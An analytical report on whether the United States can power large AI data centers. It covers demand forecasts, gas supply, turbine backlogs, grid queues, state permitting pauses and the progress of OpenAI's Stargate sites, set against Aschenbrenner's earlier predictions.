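The case against the forecasts starts with a 1999 Forbes article in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that computers and the internet would use half of American electricity within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated the actual share at about 3 percent. Partly because of expectations like these and partly because of deregulation, developers built far more gas plants than the country needed, and several developers went bankrupt. The construction record, which 2025 nearly matched, was set at the end of that boom.

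Critics see the same pattern now. Utilities' forecasts of growth in peak demand over the next five years rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. That is 33 GW a year, about three times the rise in average load in 2026. Forecasts can count the same campus more than once, because a developer can ask several utilities to serve it before choosing one site. National Law Review's *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix* reports that total demand rose only about 1 percent in the first half of this year. Even a 2 percent rise isn't unusual, since consumption grew faster than that in three years of the decade to 2024. PJM's shortfall is also partly a forecast, because it compares supply with the demand PJM expects in 2028. Ostrovsky notes that prices have risen much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centers but where prices depend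 less on forecasts.

The 1999 comparison is a much better reason to doubt forecasts for 2030, especially those that count announced projects, than to doubt estimates of current use. Huber and Mills were badly wrong about how much electricity computers already used, but today's estimates of current use rest on chip sales, permits and satellite images, and different methods roughly agree.

Fuel prices are also evidence against a national shortage. EIA says the price of natural gas for power plants fell 9 percent in the second and third quarters of 2026, and expects another fall of 19 percent in 2027. Real electricity prices have been roughly flat since the early 2000s. Ostrovsky says the United States will "probably" generate enough, because electricity costs little compared with chips and companies that can afford the chips can pay for it. It seems most plausible that power is scarce in particular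 places and at particular hours, above all in PJM, and that the national forecasts at the top of the range are too high.

Developers are planning as if the demand will materialize. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) found that they canceled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants that were in planning at the start of 2025, and that planned gas plants should now generate about as much as planned solar and wind. But the capacity that federal regulators expect is smaller than the trend in AI would require. According to UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*, they expect 123.6 GW of new renewable capacity by August 2029 and a net 11.6 GW of fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. Given the capacity factors of solar and wind, these additions could supply a constant load of 40 to 54 GW, which would have to cover every new use of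 electricity in the country. Ostrovsky's 100 GW for AI alone would average 60 to 80 GW, so data centers would have to build many of their own plants, or the existing gas fleet would have to run much more.

The disagreement should become easier to judge in 2027. If AI uses about 3 percent of American electricity this year, or about 130 TWh, another doubling would add as much again. EIA expects consumption from all uses to rise by only 64 TWh in 2027. In August it expected a rise of 123 TWh, and the difference comes mostly from a higher estimate for 2026. If the latest forecast is right, AI's growth on the American grid is about to slow sharply. Idle chips and rising power prices would then point to a power shortage, while canceled campuses and falling prices would suggest that the demand never existed.

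## Gas, turbines, grid connections and permits

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that the United States could power a 100 GW cluster with natural gas. He calculates how much gas the cluster would burn and how many wells and power plants it would need, and finds the project "surprisingly doable". One of his calculations is wrong by more than a factor of ten, but the error matters little because fuel was never the hard part. His estimates of what the plants would cost and how soon they could run have held up much less well.

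### The gas

The Marcellus and Utica shales, the gas fields around Pennsylvania, were producing about 36 billion cubic feet (Bcf) a day when he wrote. He says this could continuously run just under 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. A footnote gives a general rule of 0.13 kWh per cubic foot, which works out to 195 GW for the two fields. That is between his two figures, so the rule is a fair basis for checking the rest.

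1. A 100 GW cluster uses 2,400 GWh a day.
2. At 0.13 kWh per cubic foot, that takes about 18.5 Bcf a day, or half of what the two fields produce.
3. A new well produces about 0.01 Bcf a day, so the cluster needs about 1,850 wells.
4. Each well yields about 20 Bcf over its life. The cluster burns about 560 Bcf a month, which uses up 28 wells.

At the third step, Aschenbrenner estimates that 1,200 wells would be enough. That would be true only if the plants turned two-thirds of the gas's energy into electricity, which is more than the best plants manage. At the fourth step, he says two new wells a month would replace what the cluster uses up, so one drilling rig could sustain it. His own figures imply 28 wells a month, or 22 if every plant is combined-cycle, which would take seven to ten rigs.

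Even that is optimistic for the first few years, because shale wells produce much of their gas early. If output from the first 1,850 wells fell by half within a year, drillers would have to add about 75 wells a month to maintain output, which would take 25 rigs.

His conclusion about fuel still holds. The Marcellus had about 40 rigs in 2024 and 80 in 2019, so the region has handled an extra 40 before. Those 40 rigs would take 15 months to drill the first wells, rather than ten. If newer chips let 100 million H100-equivalents run on about 27 GW, the cluster would need only 5 Bcf of gas a day, much less than he thought.

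| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New wells for 100 GW | about 1,200 | about 1,850 |
| Time to drill them with 40 rigs | 10 months | 15 months |
| Wells a month to replace depletion | 2 | 20 to 30 |
| Cost of 100 GW of plants | about $100 billion | about $216 billion |
| Time to get a combined-cycle plant | about 2 years | 4 to 7 years for a new order |

He doesn't estimate how 18.5 Bcf a day of new demand would affect the price everyone else pays for gas, though it equals about a quarter of the shale gas the country produced in 2020. He also doesn't discuss pipelines. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked the pipeline that was to supply a 2.45 GW campus on the Mexican border, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power plants.

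### What a gas plant costs now

Aschenbrenner priced gas plants at under $1,000 per kilowatt. *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says* (Saul, 2026) reports that the average combined-cycle project cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023. At that price, 100 GW would cost about $216 billion.

Some new gas plants still look cheap. GridLab's *New Report Finds Rising Cost of New Gas Plants Outpacing Planning Assumptions* (2025) gives $1,116 per kilowatt for plants due in 2026 and $1,427 for those due in 2027. The consultancy E3 explains that developers of plants opening in 2026 bought their main equipment more than two years earlier, before the rush of orders. Anyone who ordered equipment when Aschenbrenner's essay came out in June 2024 would have got much better terms than someone ordering today.

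Gas turbine prices are still rising. The research firm Wood Mackenzie forecasts that turbines alone will reach $600 per kilowatt, nearly three times their 2019 price (E&E News, *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says*). An analyst at the firm estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which would imply a total of $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt.

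Yet the price of the plants matters little to the argument. A 100 GW cluster would cost about $3 trillion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, so the extra $116 billion adds less than 4 percent. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, estimates that generation makes up about 7 percent of a data center's cost. They think paying double for power that arrives sooner could easily be worth it.

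### The wait for turbines

Paying double may not get a turbine any sooner. Aschenbrenner's two-year figure is roughly how long it takes to build a combined-cycle plant once the equipment is about to ship. By June 2026 the wait for the turbines had grown to as long as seven years, according to Cleanview.

Seven years is the top of the range for turbine waits. A manufacturer quoted by S&P Global in 2025 put the usual wait across all models at one to two years, with a lot of variation. Marshall (2026), in *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*, cites utility filings in which the time to bring gas power online rose by only 23 percent from 2023 to 2025. But many of the plants under way in such filings ordered early, so the filings are weaker evidence about waits for new buyers. Latitude Media's *Gas turbine prices are up and aren't going down anytime soon* reports that new combined-cycle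 plants often can't expect to come online until 2030 or 2031, and that one buyer paid $25 million just to reserve a turbine for a plant due to open in 2030.

The order book at GE Vernova, one of the three largest gas turbine makers, fits the longer estimates. In July, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. In October, dpa-AFX's German wire report *KI-Stromhunger* projected that it would end the year with at least 130 GW under contract. When its chief executive, Scott Strazik, spoke to investors in December, the company was also selling slots for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Strazik expects 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would mean the company had effectively sold out through 2032.

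GE Vernova plans to be able to make 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030. Even at that rate, 130 GW would take more than four years to make, and buyers worldwide are waiting for turbines too. Patel's essay estimated that the three largest makers together would sell about 100 GW over five years. On that estimate, Aschenbrenner's single cluster would have taken every large gas turbine they made from 2025 to 2030.

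### Why the makers don't just build more factories

A turbine factory has to earn back its cost over decades. Patel and his co-author calculate that, at normal profit margins, a new one is worth building only if the AI boom lasts 10 to 30 years. Turbine makers expanded for the gas boom of the early 2000s, and its collapse nearly bankrupted some of them. Cleanview says all three makers told investors they would not expand much this time and would raise prices and profits instead.

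Buyers could in principle remove that risk by paying up front. The three makers combined were spending about $5 billion a year on investment, so an extra $100 billion for 100 GW of turbines would cover 20 years of it, while adding only a small amount to the cost of the data centers. Something like this has started to happen. Strazik says GE Vernova has already collected more than half the price of an order of nearly 8 GW for a single SoftBank site in Ohio, but the company doesn't expect shipments for it to pick up until 2028 and 2029.

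GE Vernova is also expanding. It expects to install about 80 percent of the new machinery by the end of 2027, each machine takes another six to 12 months to reach full output, and Strazik says 30 GW a year is not the limit. So more spending does increase supply, but only after three or four years. That is soon enough to help clusters planned for the early 2030s but too late for Aschenbrenner's dates.

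### Engines, jet turbines and batteries

Developers who can't wait have bought other kinds of generating equipment and installed it next to the data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended this approach in October 2024. It expected ten-year delays for power lines and grid connections, and judged on-site generation the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years.

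Developers buy whatever generating equipment manufacturers have had spare capacity to make. Some use turbines derived from jet engines, and others use banks of large piston engines, the kind that drive cruise ships. SpaceX uses gas turbines on trailers. The developers of Project Jupiter, the campus on the Mexican border, plan to power it with fuel cells, which until recently powered office parks at a few megawatts each.

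Batteries smooth the load and cover short failures. tED magazine's *Massive Texas data centers spark construction of gas power plants* describes GW Ranch, a West Texas site planned to have 7.65 GW of gas, 1.8 GW of batteries and 750 MW of solar, with first power in the first half of 2027. Patel (2026) reported in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* that Google's new campus there combines wind, solar, batteries and gas.

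This route costs more in fuel because, by Aschenbrenner's figures, simple generators burn about two-thirds more gas than combined-cycle plants for the same electricity. Running 1 GW for a year would take about 88 Bcf instead of 53, or $350 million instead of $210 million at $4 per thousand cubic feet. The extra $140 million is about half a percent of what the servers cost.

Construction is a bigger expense. Cleanview puts a typical data center without its chips at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The chief executive of Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus in Texas, puts the company's own cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. A combined-cycle plant at today's prices accounts for only about $2 billion of that difference, so the rest probably comes from rushed construction, spare equipment and some expensive mistakes.

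On-site power can still be worth the extra cost. A gigawatt of servers costs about $26 billion, and if they are obsolete after three years, as Patel's essay assumes, each year they sit idle wastes nearly $9 billion. Paying $8 billion to $10 billion more for the site therefore breaks even if it gets the chips running about a year earlier. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of on-site power, since a company that knew its grid connection would be late could order the chips later.

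It is less clear than it looked in 2025 that on-site power gets the chips running earlier. The first two buildings at Abilene went up in a year, faster than any others Cleanview has measured, but the next ones ran late. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. The first campus to pass 1 GW was New Carlisle in Indiana, which takes its power from the grid. Comparing two sites doesn't settle much, especially as Abilene was a first attempt.

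A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. GW Ranch's developer guarantees customers a path to a little over 5 GW from 7.65 GW of gas plants, which suggests the site will have about 50% more capacity than its data centers will use. Buyers of on-site power therefore add to the turbine shortage they are trying to avoid. The Information reported in late 2025 that makers of small turbines had virtually sold out until 2028.

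### Permitted and built in Texas

Texas has gone furthest with on-site gas. By 20 November 2026 its data centers had permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. That is almost a third of the capacity of all gas plants now operating in the state, which is about 84 GW.

Very little of the permitted capacity in Texas exists. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* counted about 3 GW operating or under construction, of the 24 GW then permitted. The rest was waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead. National totals deserve similar caution. Beecher Local's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* (2026) cites a count by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, of 252 GW of gas plants in development nationwide, a third of them in Texas. GE Vernova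 would need more than eight years to supply that much, even at its 2030 rate.

The permits come fast. Crusoe got one for a 360 MW plant at Abilene six days after applying. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* describes the simplified Texas permit behind many of these plants, and calculates that nine of the plants could emit more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as 35 coal plants. Actual emissions are usually below the permitted maximum.

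### The queue for the grid

A data center has to wait for a utility to agree to serve it, and new power plants have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper by a company with an obvious interest in more electricity, puts the wait for power plants at four to six years and the average time to complete a new transmission line at more than ten. The wait for data centers varies by place. According to Cleanview, it rose from two years to as much as seven in Northern Virginia, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests for a while.

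Much of the demand in the queue for grid connections is speculative. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has requests from large customers to connect 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand it has ever served. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, quotes the state's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Speculative requests make it harder for the utility to decide which power lines to build, and serious customers have to wait behind them.

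Texas has tried to shorten the queue with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6. Applicants must now show that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also accept that ERCOT can cut their power in an emergency.

That last condition is a simple form of flexible connection. A customer who agrees to switch off in the grid's few worst hours can connect without waiting for new lines. Duke University's estimate of 76 GW of spare grid capacity is based on about 22 hours of cuts a year. Idling a gigawatt of servers for 22 hours wastes about $22 million of their value, assuming they last three years, which is far less than the cost of building a private power plant. Batteries or on-site engines could cover some of those hours, and Nvidia and a startup called Emerald AI have shown that operators can instead shift work to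 another data center, according to The Information.

Surprisingly few companies have taken such a good deal. One likely reason is that a training run on one campus stops entirely when the campus shuts down. Another is that the 76 GW is spread across the country, in amounts that suit a 100 MW site much better than a 5 GW one. According to Patel's essay, all 76 GW would be used up by 2028 in fast-growth scenarios.

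### What Washington has done

Federal action since January 2025 has mostly come through executive orders. That month, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal land for gigawatt-scale AI data centers. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and in July 2025 he revoked Biden's order and signed his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Trump's order covers projects that add more than 100 MW of demand or involve at least $500 million of investment, and it directs agencies to exempt more of them from lengthy reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. It also provides for building on federal land, as Biden's did, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

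In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines and gas pipelines, to take up a rule on connecting customers larger than 20 MW to the grid. He asked for final action by the end of April 2026. The need was clear at the grid operator PJM, which considered 12 proposals for handling the growth in demand and approved none, according to The Information.

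These steps resemble what Anthropic asked for in July 2025, which it argued the president could do without new laws. But they don't cover the approvals that have mattered most since then. States issue the air permits for on-site gas plants, counties and cities decide zoning, and Texas's main grid is largely outside FERC's authority. Anthropic's paper lists state and local zoning among the most common reasons energy projects fail. Anthropic also calculated that a gigawatt-scale training site would need all its approvals by 2026 to be running in 2028, so new federal rules would now come too late for that year's clusters.

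### Texas pauses, and voters turn

Aschenbrenner wrote that unshackled American business could build like no one else, "at least in red states". Texas was the obvious example. In November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development", but within a year he had stopped issuing permits.

The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Abbott ordered regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the grid equipment they need. On 3 August he ordered an audit of their power use, water use, ownership and tax breaks, and told ERCOT to refuse a connection to any project that failed the audit.

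Under the August order, ERCOT could hold back only customers asking for at least 75 MW from its grid, so a campus with its own power plant could carry on, as KERA's *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) explains. On 21 September Abbott closed this gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for any data center project. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) points out that this caught developers who had gone off the grid to avoid such delays, along with separate companies building power plants for them.

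The pause lasted eight weeks and may not have stopped every permit. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, said some permits kept moving, while the regulator said it was complying. On 16 November the regulator resumed normal review, more than three weeks before ERCOT's audit reports were due, and within days it approved about 5 GW of on-site gas power.

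Developers are trying to get permits before Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in the 3 November election, takes office on 19 January. She promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections, but has said she can't stop projects that already have permits. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she also wants data center companies to hire skilled union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. Cleanview expects another 4 to 8 GW of approvals before she takes office. On 16 December the regulator's commissioners vote on Chevron's plant for Microsoft, which has a 20-year contract for 2.67 GW.

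Some campuses will not get their permits in time. One being built for Anthropic south of Dallas needs about 1.6 GW and will have no utility connection, but it has a permit for only 490 MW. Construction is already well under way, and Cleanview sees no way for the campus to get its second permit before Abbott leaves office.

A moratorium may not last long. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* describes a state senator's bill, with a majority of the Senate as joint authors, that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from September 2027. The legislature meets for 140 days from January.

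New Mexico is also moving toward a moratorium. When four Democratic legislators proposed one in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". According to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), a legislator who helped bring Project Jupiter to the state now supports a moratorium, as does the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause new large projects on her first day. Lawmakers are discussing an 18-month pause.

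Other states may follow. Based on preliminary election results, Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) counted 12 supporters of bans or moratoriums among the 34 governors elected in November, including half of the Democrats and 8 percent of the Republicans.

### Residents' reasons and their bills

Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water and air pollution. Hinojosa also campaigned on the complaint that residents have no say. Secrecy has made this worse. In Texas, as few as 28 percent of data centers answered a mandatory state survey of their water use. The promised benefits also look small in some places. Oracle representatives say Abilene will bring 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. Kern reports that the city's sales tax revenue was running 34 percent ahead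 of the previous year, but also that rents have risen nearly 50 percent.

The evidence on bills is strongest in PJM's territory, where the price of reserving power plants rose elevenfold between the 2024/25 and 2028/29 auctions. If a utility passes on the whole price, a household that draws 2.5 kW when the grid is at its peak would pay about $300 a year for this, up from about $26. If data centers account for nearly half of that $300, as the market monitor's estimate suggests, their part of the household's bill is about $12 a month.

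Elsewhere, data centers affect bills mainly through the cost of new plants. A utility that builds for a data center normally spreads the cost over all its customers, who must keep paying it if the data center leaves. The Information reports that two campuses in Wisconsin could require the state's main utility to double its capacity to about 11 GW. New gas plants are also an expensive way to add capacity. Gas Outlook's *Gas plant costs rise* (2026) puts the cost of power from new combined-cycle plants at $51 to $129 per megawatt-hour, with an average of $90, compared with $37 to $99 for onshore wind.

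Making data centers build their own plants protects neighbors from only some of this. The 26 GW of plants with permits in Texas would burn nearly 5 Bcf of gas a day at full power, and their developers compete with utilities for the same turbines. So far gas prices show no sign of strain, and power prices have risen much less in Texas than in PJM's area. Mid-Atlantic residents' complaints about their bills seem justified, but what Texans are complaining about mostly hasn't happened to them so far.

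### Are the barriers "entirely self-made"?

Aschenbrenner blames climate commitments and slow permits for holding back the power supply for US data centers. The climate commitments have been the easier obstacle to overcome. He named Microsoft, Google and Amazon as companies whose green pledges ruled out gas, and all three now have gas projects in Texas without any government having forced them.

Permits are a barrier in some places. In New Jersey, regulators and opponents have repeatedly blocked an air permit for a data center that Microsoft will use, and a stricter permit would take years. Texas is close to a test of what happens without that barrier, because a developer there could get a power plant approved in under a week. Before the pause, the state had more than 20 GW of permits but about 3 GW of plants, and most of the gap was due to a lack of customers, money or machines.

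Equipment and workers are scarce regardless of regulation. Transformers and circuit breakers from American factories take about three years to arrive, according to Anthropic's paper. Building 1.2 GW at Abilene took more than 5,000 workers. Patel's essay scales that up to about 417,000 workers for 100 GW, while the US has 800,000 electricians. Patel expects high pay to attract enough workers, and the number needed should fall with practice.

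The turbine shortage is arguably self-made too, because it comes from decisions not to build factories. If a government had guaranteed a few hundred billion dollars of orders in 2024, turbine output might have reached 30 GW a year by now instead of in 2030. But that would have been an industrial subsidy, and Aschenbrenner asked for deregulation. The word "entirely" is wrong for clusters due by 2030.

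He proposed that the federal government override the rules through exemptions from environmental review and national control of power lines and rights of way. That has become much harder politically. Data Center Watch found that 78 percent of the winning candidates for Congress whose positions it checked want to regulate or restrict data centers.

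## Stargate in the United States, 2025 to 2026

President Trump announced Stargate, a program of very large data centers for OpenAI, at the White House on 21 January 2025. It is a good test of whether private companies can build in the United States on anything like the scale Aschenbrenner wanted. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for the company's finances and OpenAI for its operations. Both provided the initial equity, along with the cloud computing provider Oracle and the investment fund MGX.

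MGX belongs to the United Arab Emirates, according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025). So Gulf money helped launch a project whose stated purpose was American leadership in AI. The investment is consistent with Aschenbrenner's siting rule, since a shareholder in a Texas data center can't seize it the way a host government could. But it suggests that American companies wanted Gulf capital even for data centers in the United States. OpenAI has since used the Stargate name for a campus in the Emirates too.

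The partners were slow to sign contracts. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in March 2025 that he had none yet. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* cites a Wall Street Journal report from that summer that the venture planned only one small data center by the end of the year. In September the partners announced five more sites. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) put the plans at 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years.

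### Abilene

Land clearing at the first site, in Abilene, West Texas, began at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that developers originally planned a cryptocurrency mine there.

OpenAI owns very little of the campus. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own it and raised about $15 billion in debt and equity, according to Notebookcheck. Oracle leases the buildings, agreed to buy about 400,000 Nvidia chips for roughly $40 billion, and provides computing power to OpenAI.

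The Abilene data center depends heavily on the grid, although it is often cited as an example of a data center with its own power plant. It had a 200 MW substation from 2022, and a 1 GW one looked complete by July 2026. Together they roughly match the 1.2 GW that the finished campus needs. Oracle has called the on-site gas plant, at about 350 MW, a backup, but it was probably more than that in the first winter, because two buildings at full load need nearly 300 MW with cooling, more than the first substation could deliver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said while visiting the site that "we're burning gas to run this data center."

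Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase, two buildings, was live. Epoch thinks only one of them was fully running by then, because a satellite image from four days earlier shows trucks and construction equipment still around the second. Its timeline, in IT power, goes like this:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
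| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The September 2026 figure is the most reliable, because Oracle gave it to investors on an earnings call. The May figure could be too early, since Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release suggesting that the third and fourth buildings still weren't online in June. The November figure is an extrapolation from how long earlier buildings took, and Kern notes that Oracle hasn't confirmed it. If it is right, the campus was about four months behind its original mid-2026 target.

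Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* attributes the outage in Abilene's first winter to cold weather that disrupted the liquid cooling. OpenAI still trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, at the site, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Only two buildings were running at the time, so the part of the training done there can't have used more than about 255,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the cluster Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026.

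### The expansion that OpenAI turned down

In September 2025 the partners also announced a possible 600 MW expansion next to the Abilene campus. They dropped it in March 2026, and there are at least four explanations.

Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), which broke the story, reported that talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The Information reported that OpenAI had already declined the expansion several weeks earlier, and that Oracle then planned to expand for a different AI customer before dropping that plan too. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information said the "real reason" was that power at the expansion site was about a year away. CNBC's source, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle*, said OpenAI wanted newer Nvidia chips than the site would have had.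 Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but it addressed the existing campus and its wider agreement with OpenAI without saying whether the expansion lease had been dropped. Shareholders were already suing the company over its disclosures about the buildout, which gave it a reason to be combative.

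Most of these accounts are compatible. If power is a year away, chips ordered now will be a generation old when they switch on, and lenders will be less willing to finance them. The chip explanation is the weakest on its own, because a new tenant can install newer chips on the same site. On 27 March, three weeks after the Bloomberg story, Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take the site, with two new buildings and a 900 MW power plant. Epoch AI projects that these two buildings will hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, about 50% more than OpenAI's eight buildings.

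Financing explains more, since Oracle was reportedly carrying over $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments and its free cash flow had turned negative. Microsoft, whose finances are much stronger, took on a site that still needed a power plant. There is little sign that demand had weakened. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta about leasing it, to keep a rival's chips out.

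### What the 10 GW counts

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI said it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029, and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Only a small fraction of the secured capacity was operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had just estimated the facility power of Abilene, the only Stargate site running, at 0.3 GW.

The 10 GW consists of signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and some of them are unrelated to the venture that Trump announced. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 GW came from Amazon. Bloomberg says Stargate has become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. OpenAI wrote that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve", though they had already changed.

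A better measure of progress is the computing capacity OpenAI can use. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) reproduces a company graphic in which this capacity grew from about 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025. Abilene accounted for between a tenth and a sixth of the 2025 total, depending on whether OpenAI was counting IT or facility power. The rest came from suppliers such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. So in Stargate's first year OpenAI relied mainly on these suppliers' data centers, most of which would probably have existed without Stargate.

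### The sites

The table lists the three kinds of capacity separately. Most of the planned figures are Epoch's estimates of facility power, and Oracle's 4.5 GW is a combined total for several campuses.

| Site | Planned | Contracted | Operating | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All of it, leased by Oracle | About 824 MW of IT power | November 2026, last two buildings unconfirmed |
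| Shackelford County, Texas (Frontier) | 2.0 GW | Part of Oracle's 4.5 GW | None | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | Part of Oracle's 4.5 GW | None | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Part of Oracle's 4.5 GW | None | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Part of Oracle's 4.5 GW | None | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | No separate figure | None | End of 2028 |
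| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | No separate figure | None | Unknown |
| Pike County, Ohio | 10 GW | About 8 GW of IT power | None | 2032, with the first 0.8 GW in 2028 |

The plans total a little over 9 GW, excluding Pike County, which OpenAI joined later. Epoch calculated in April that this capacity would run the equivalent of 20 million H100s. That is twice as many as Aschenbrenner expected in the largest cluster of 2028, on slightly less power, but they would be spread over seven sites in five states. OpenAI could use all of this capacity to train one model only if training across distant sites works at that scale.

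Finishing by the end of 2028 would meet the four-year schedule with no room for delay. Epoch estimates that the completed Abilene campus cost $31 billion, so nearly halfway through the four years, about 6 percent of the $500 billion has gone into working computers. That understates progress, because several other sites are well under way. Still, four large campuses and most of a fifth would have to be finished at about the same time.

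Stargate Frontier, in the county next to Abilene, is the furthest along of these. Vantage Data Centers is constructing all ten buildings at once. When it started, its power supplier, VoltaGrid, had a permit for only 210 gas engines with 709 MW of capacity, less than half of what the campus needs, so Vantage was in effect betting that Texas would approve the rest. Cleanview reports that VoltaGrid got a new permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW on 19 November 2026, days after the state's pause on permits ended. That is almost 30 percent more than Epoch's estimate of what the campus will draw, leaving some spare engines for breakdowns. Vantage had promised the first building for late 2026, though its chips will start running some time after the building is handed over.

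Project Jupiter, which Epoch expects to have more computing power than any other site in the world at the end of 2028, looks less certain. New Mexico had already blocked its gas pipeline once, and according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*, the expected date for the pipeline has moved to February 2027. On 24 September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which protects a company if events outside its control stop it from meeting a contract. Oracle says correctly that such notices don't in themselves establish a delay, but companies rarely send them when they are confident of the date.

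Local opposition has been a nuisance at other sites. Lordstown has banned further data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan campus.

### Pike County

The Ohio site is the first in the program to approach the size Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI (2026) announced on 17 August that it would lease about 8 GW of IT power for 20 years at the PORTS-Pike campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus. The 10 GW in the headlines is roughly the new generating capacity, which is consistent with the lease because 8 GW of computing would need 9.6 to 11.2 GW with cooling and losses.

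Aschenbrenner expected a 10 GW cluster in 2028, but Pike County will have 800 MW that year and the full 10 GW in 2032. The campus could still pass the 10 million H100-equivalents he expected well before it is finished, because chips do more computing per watt every year. At the efficiency Epoch expects in New Mexico, 8 GW would run about 24 million H100-equivalents.

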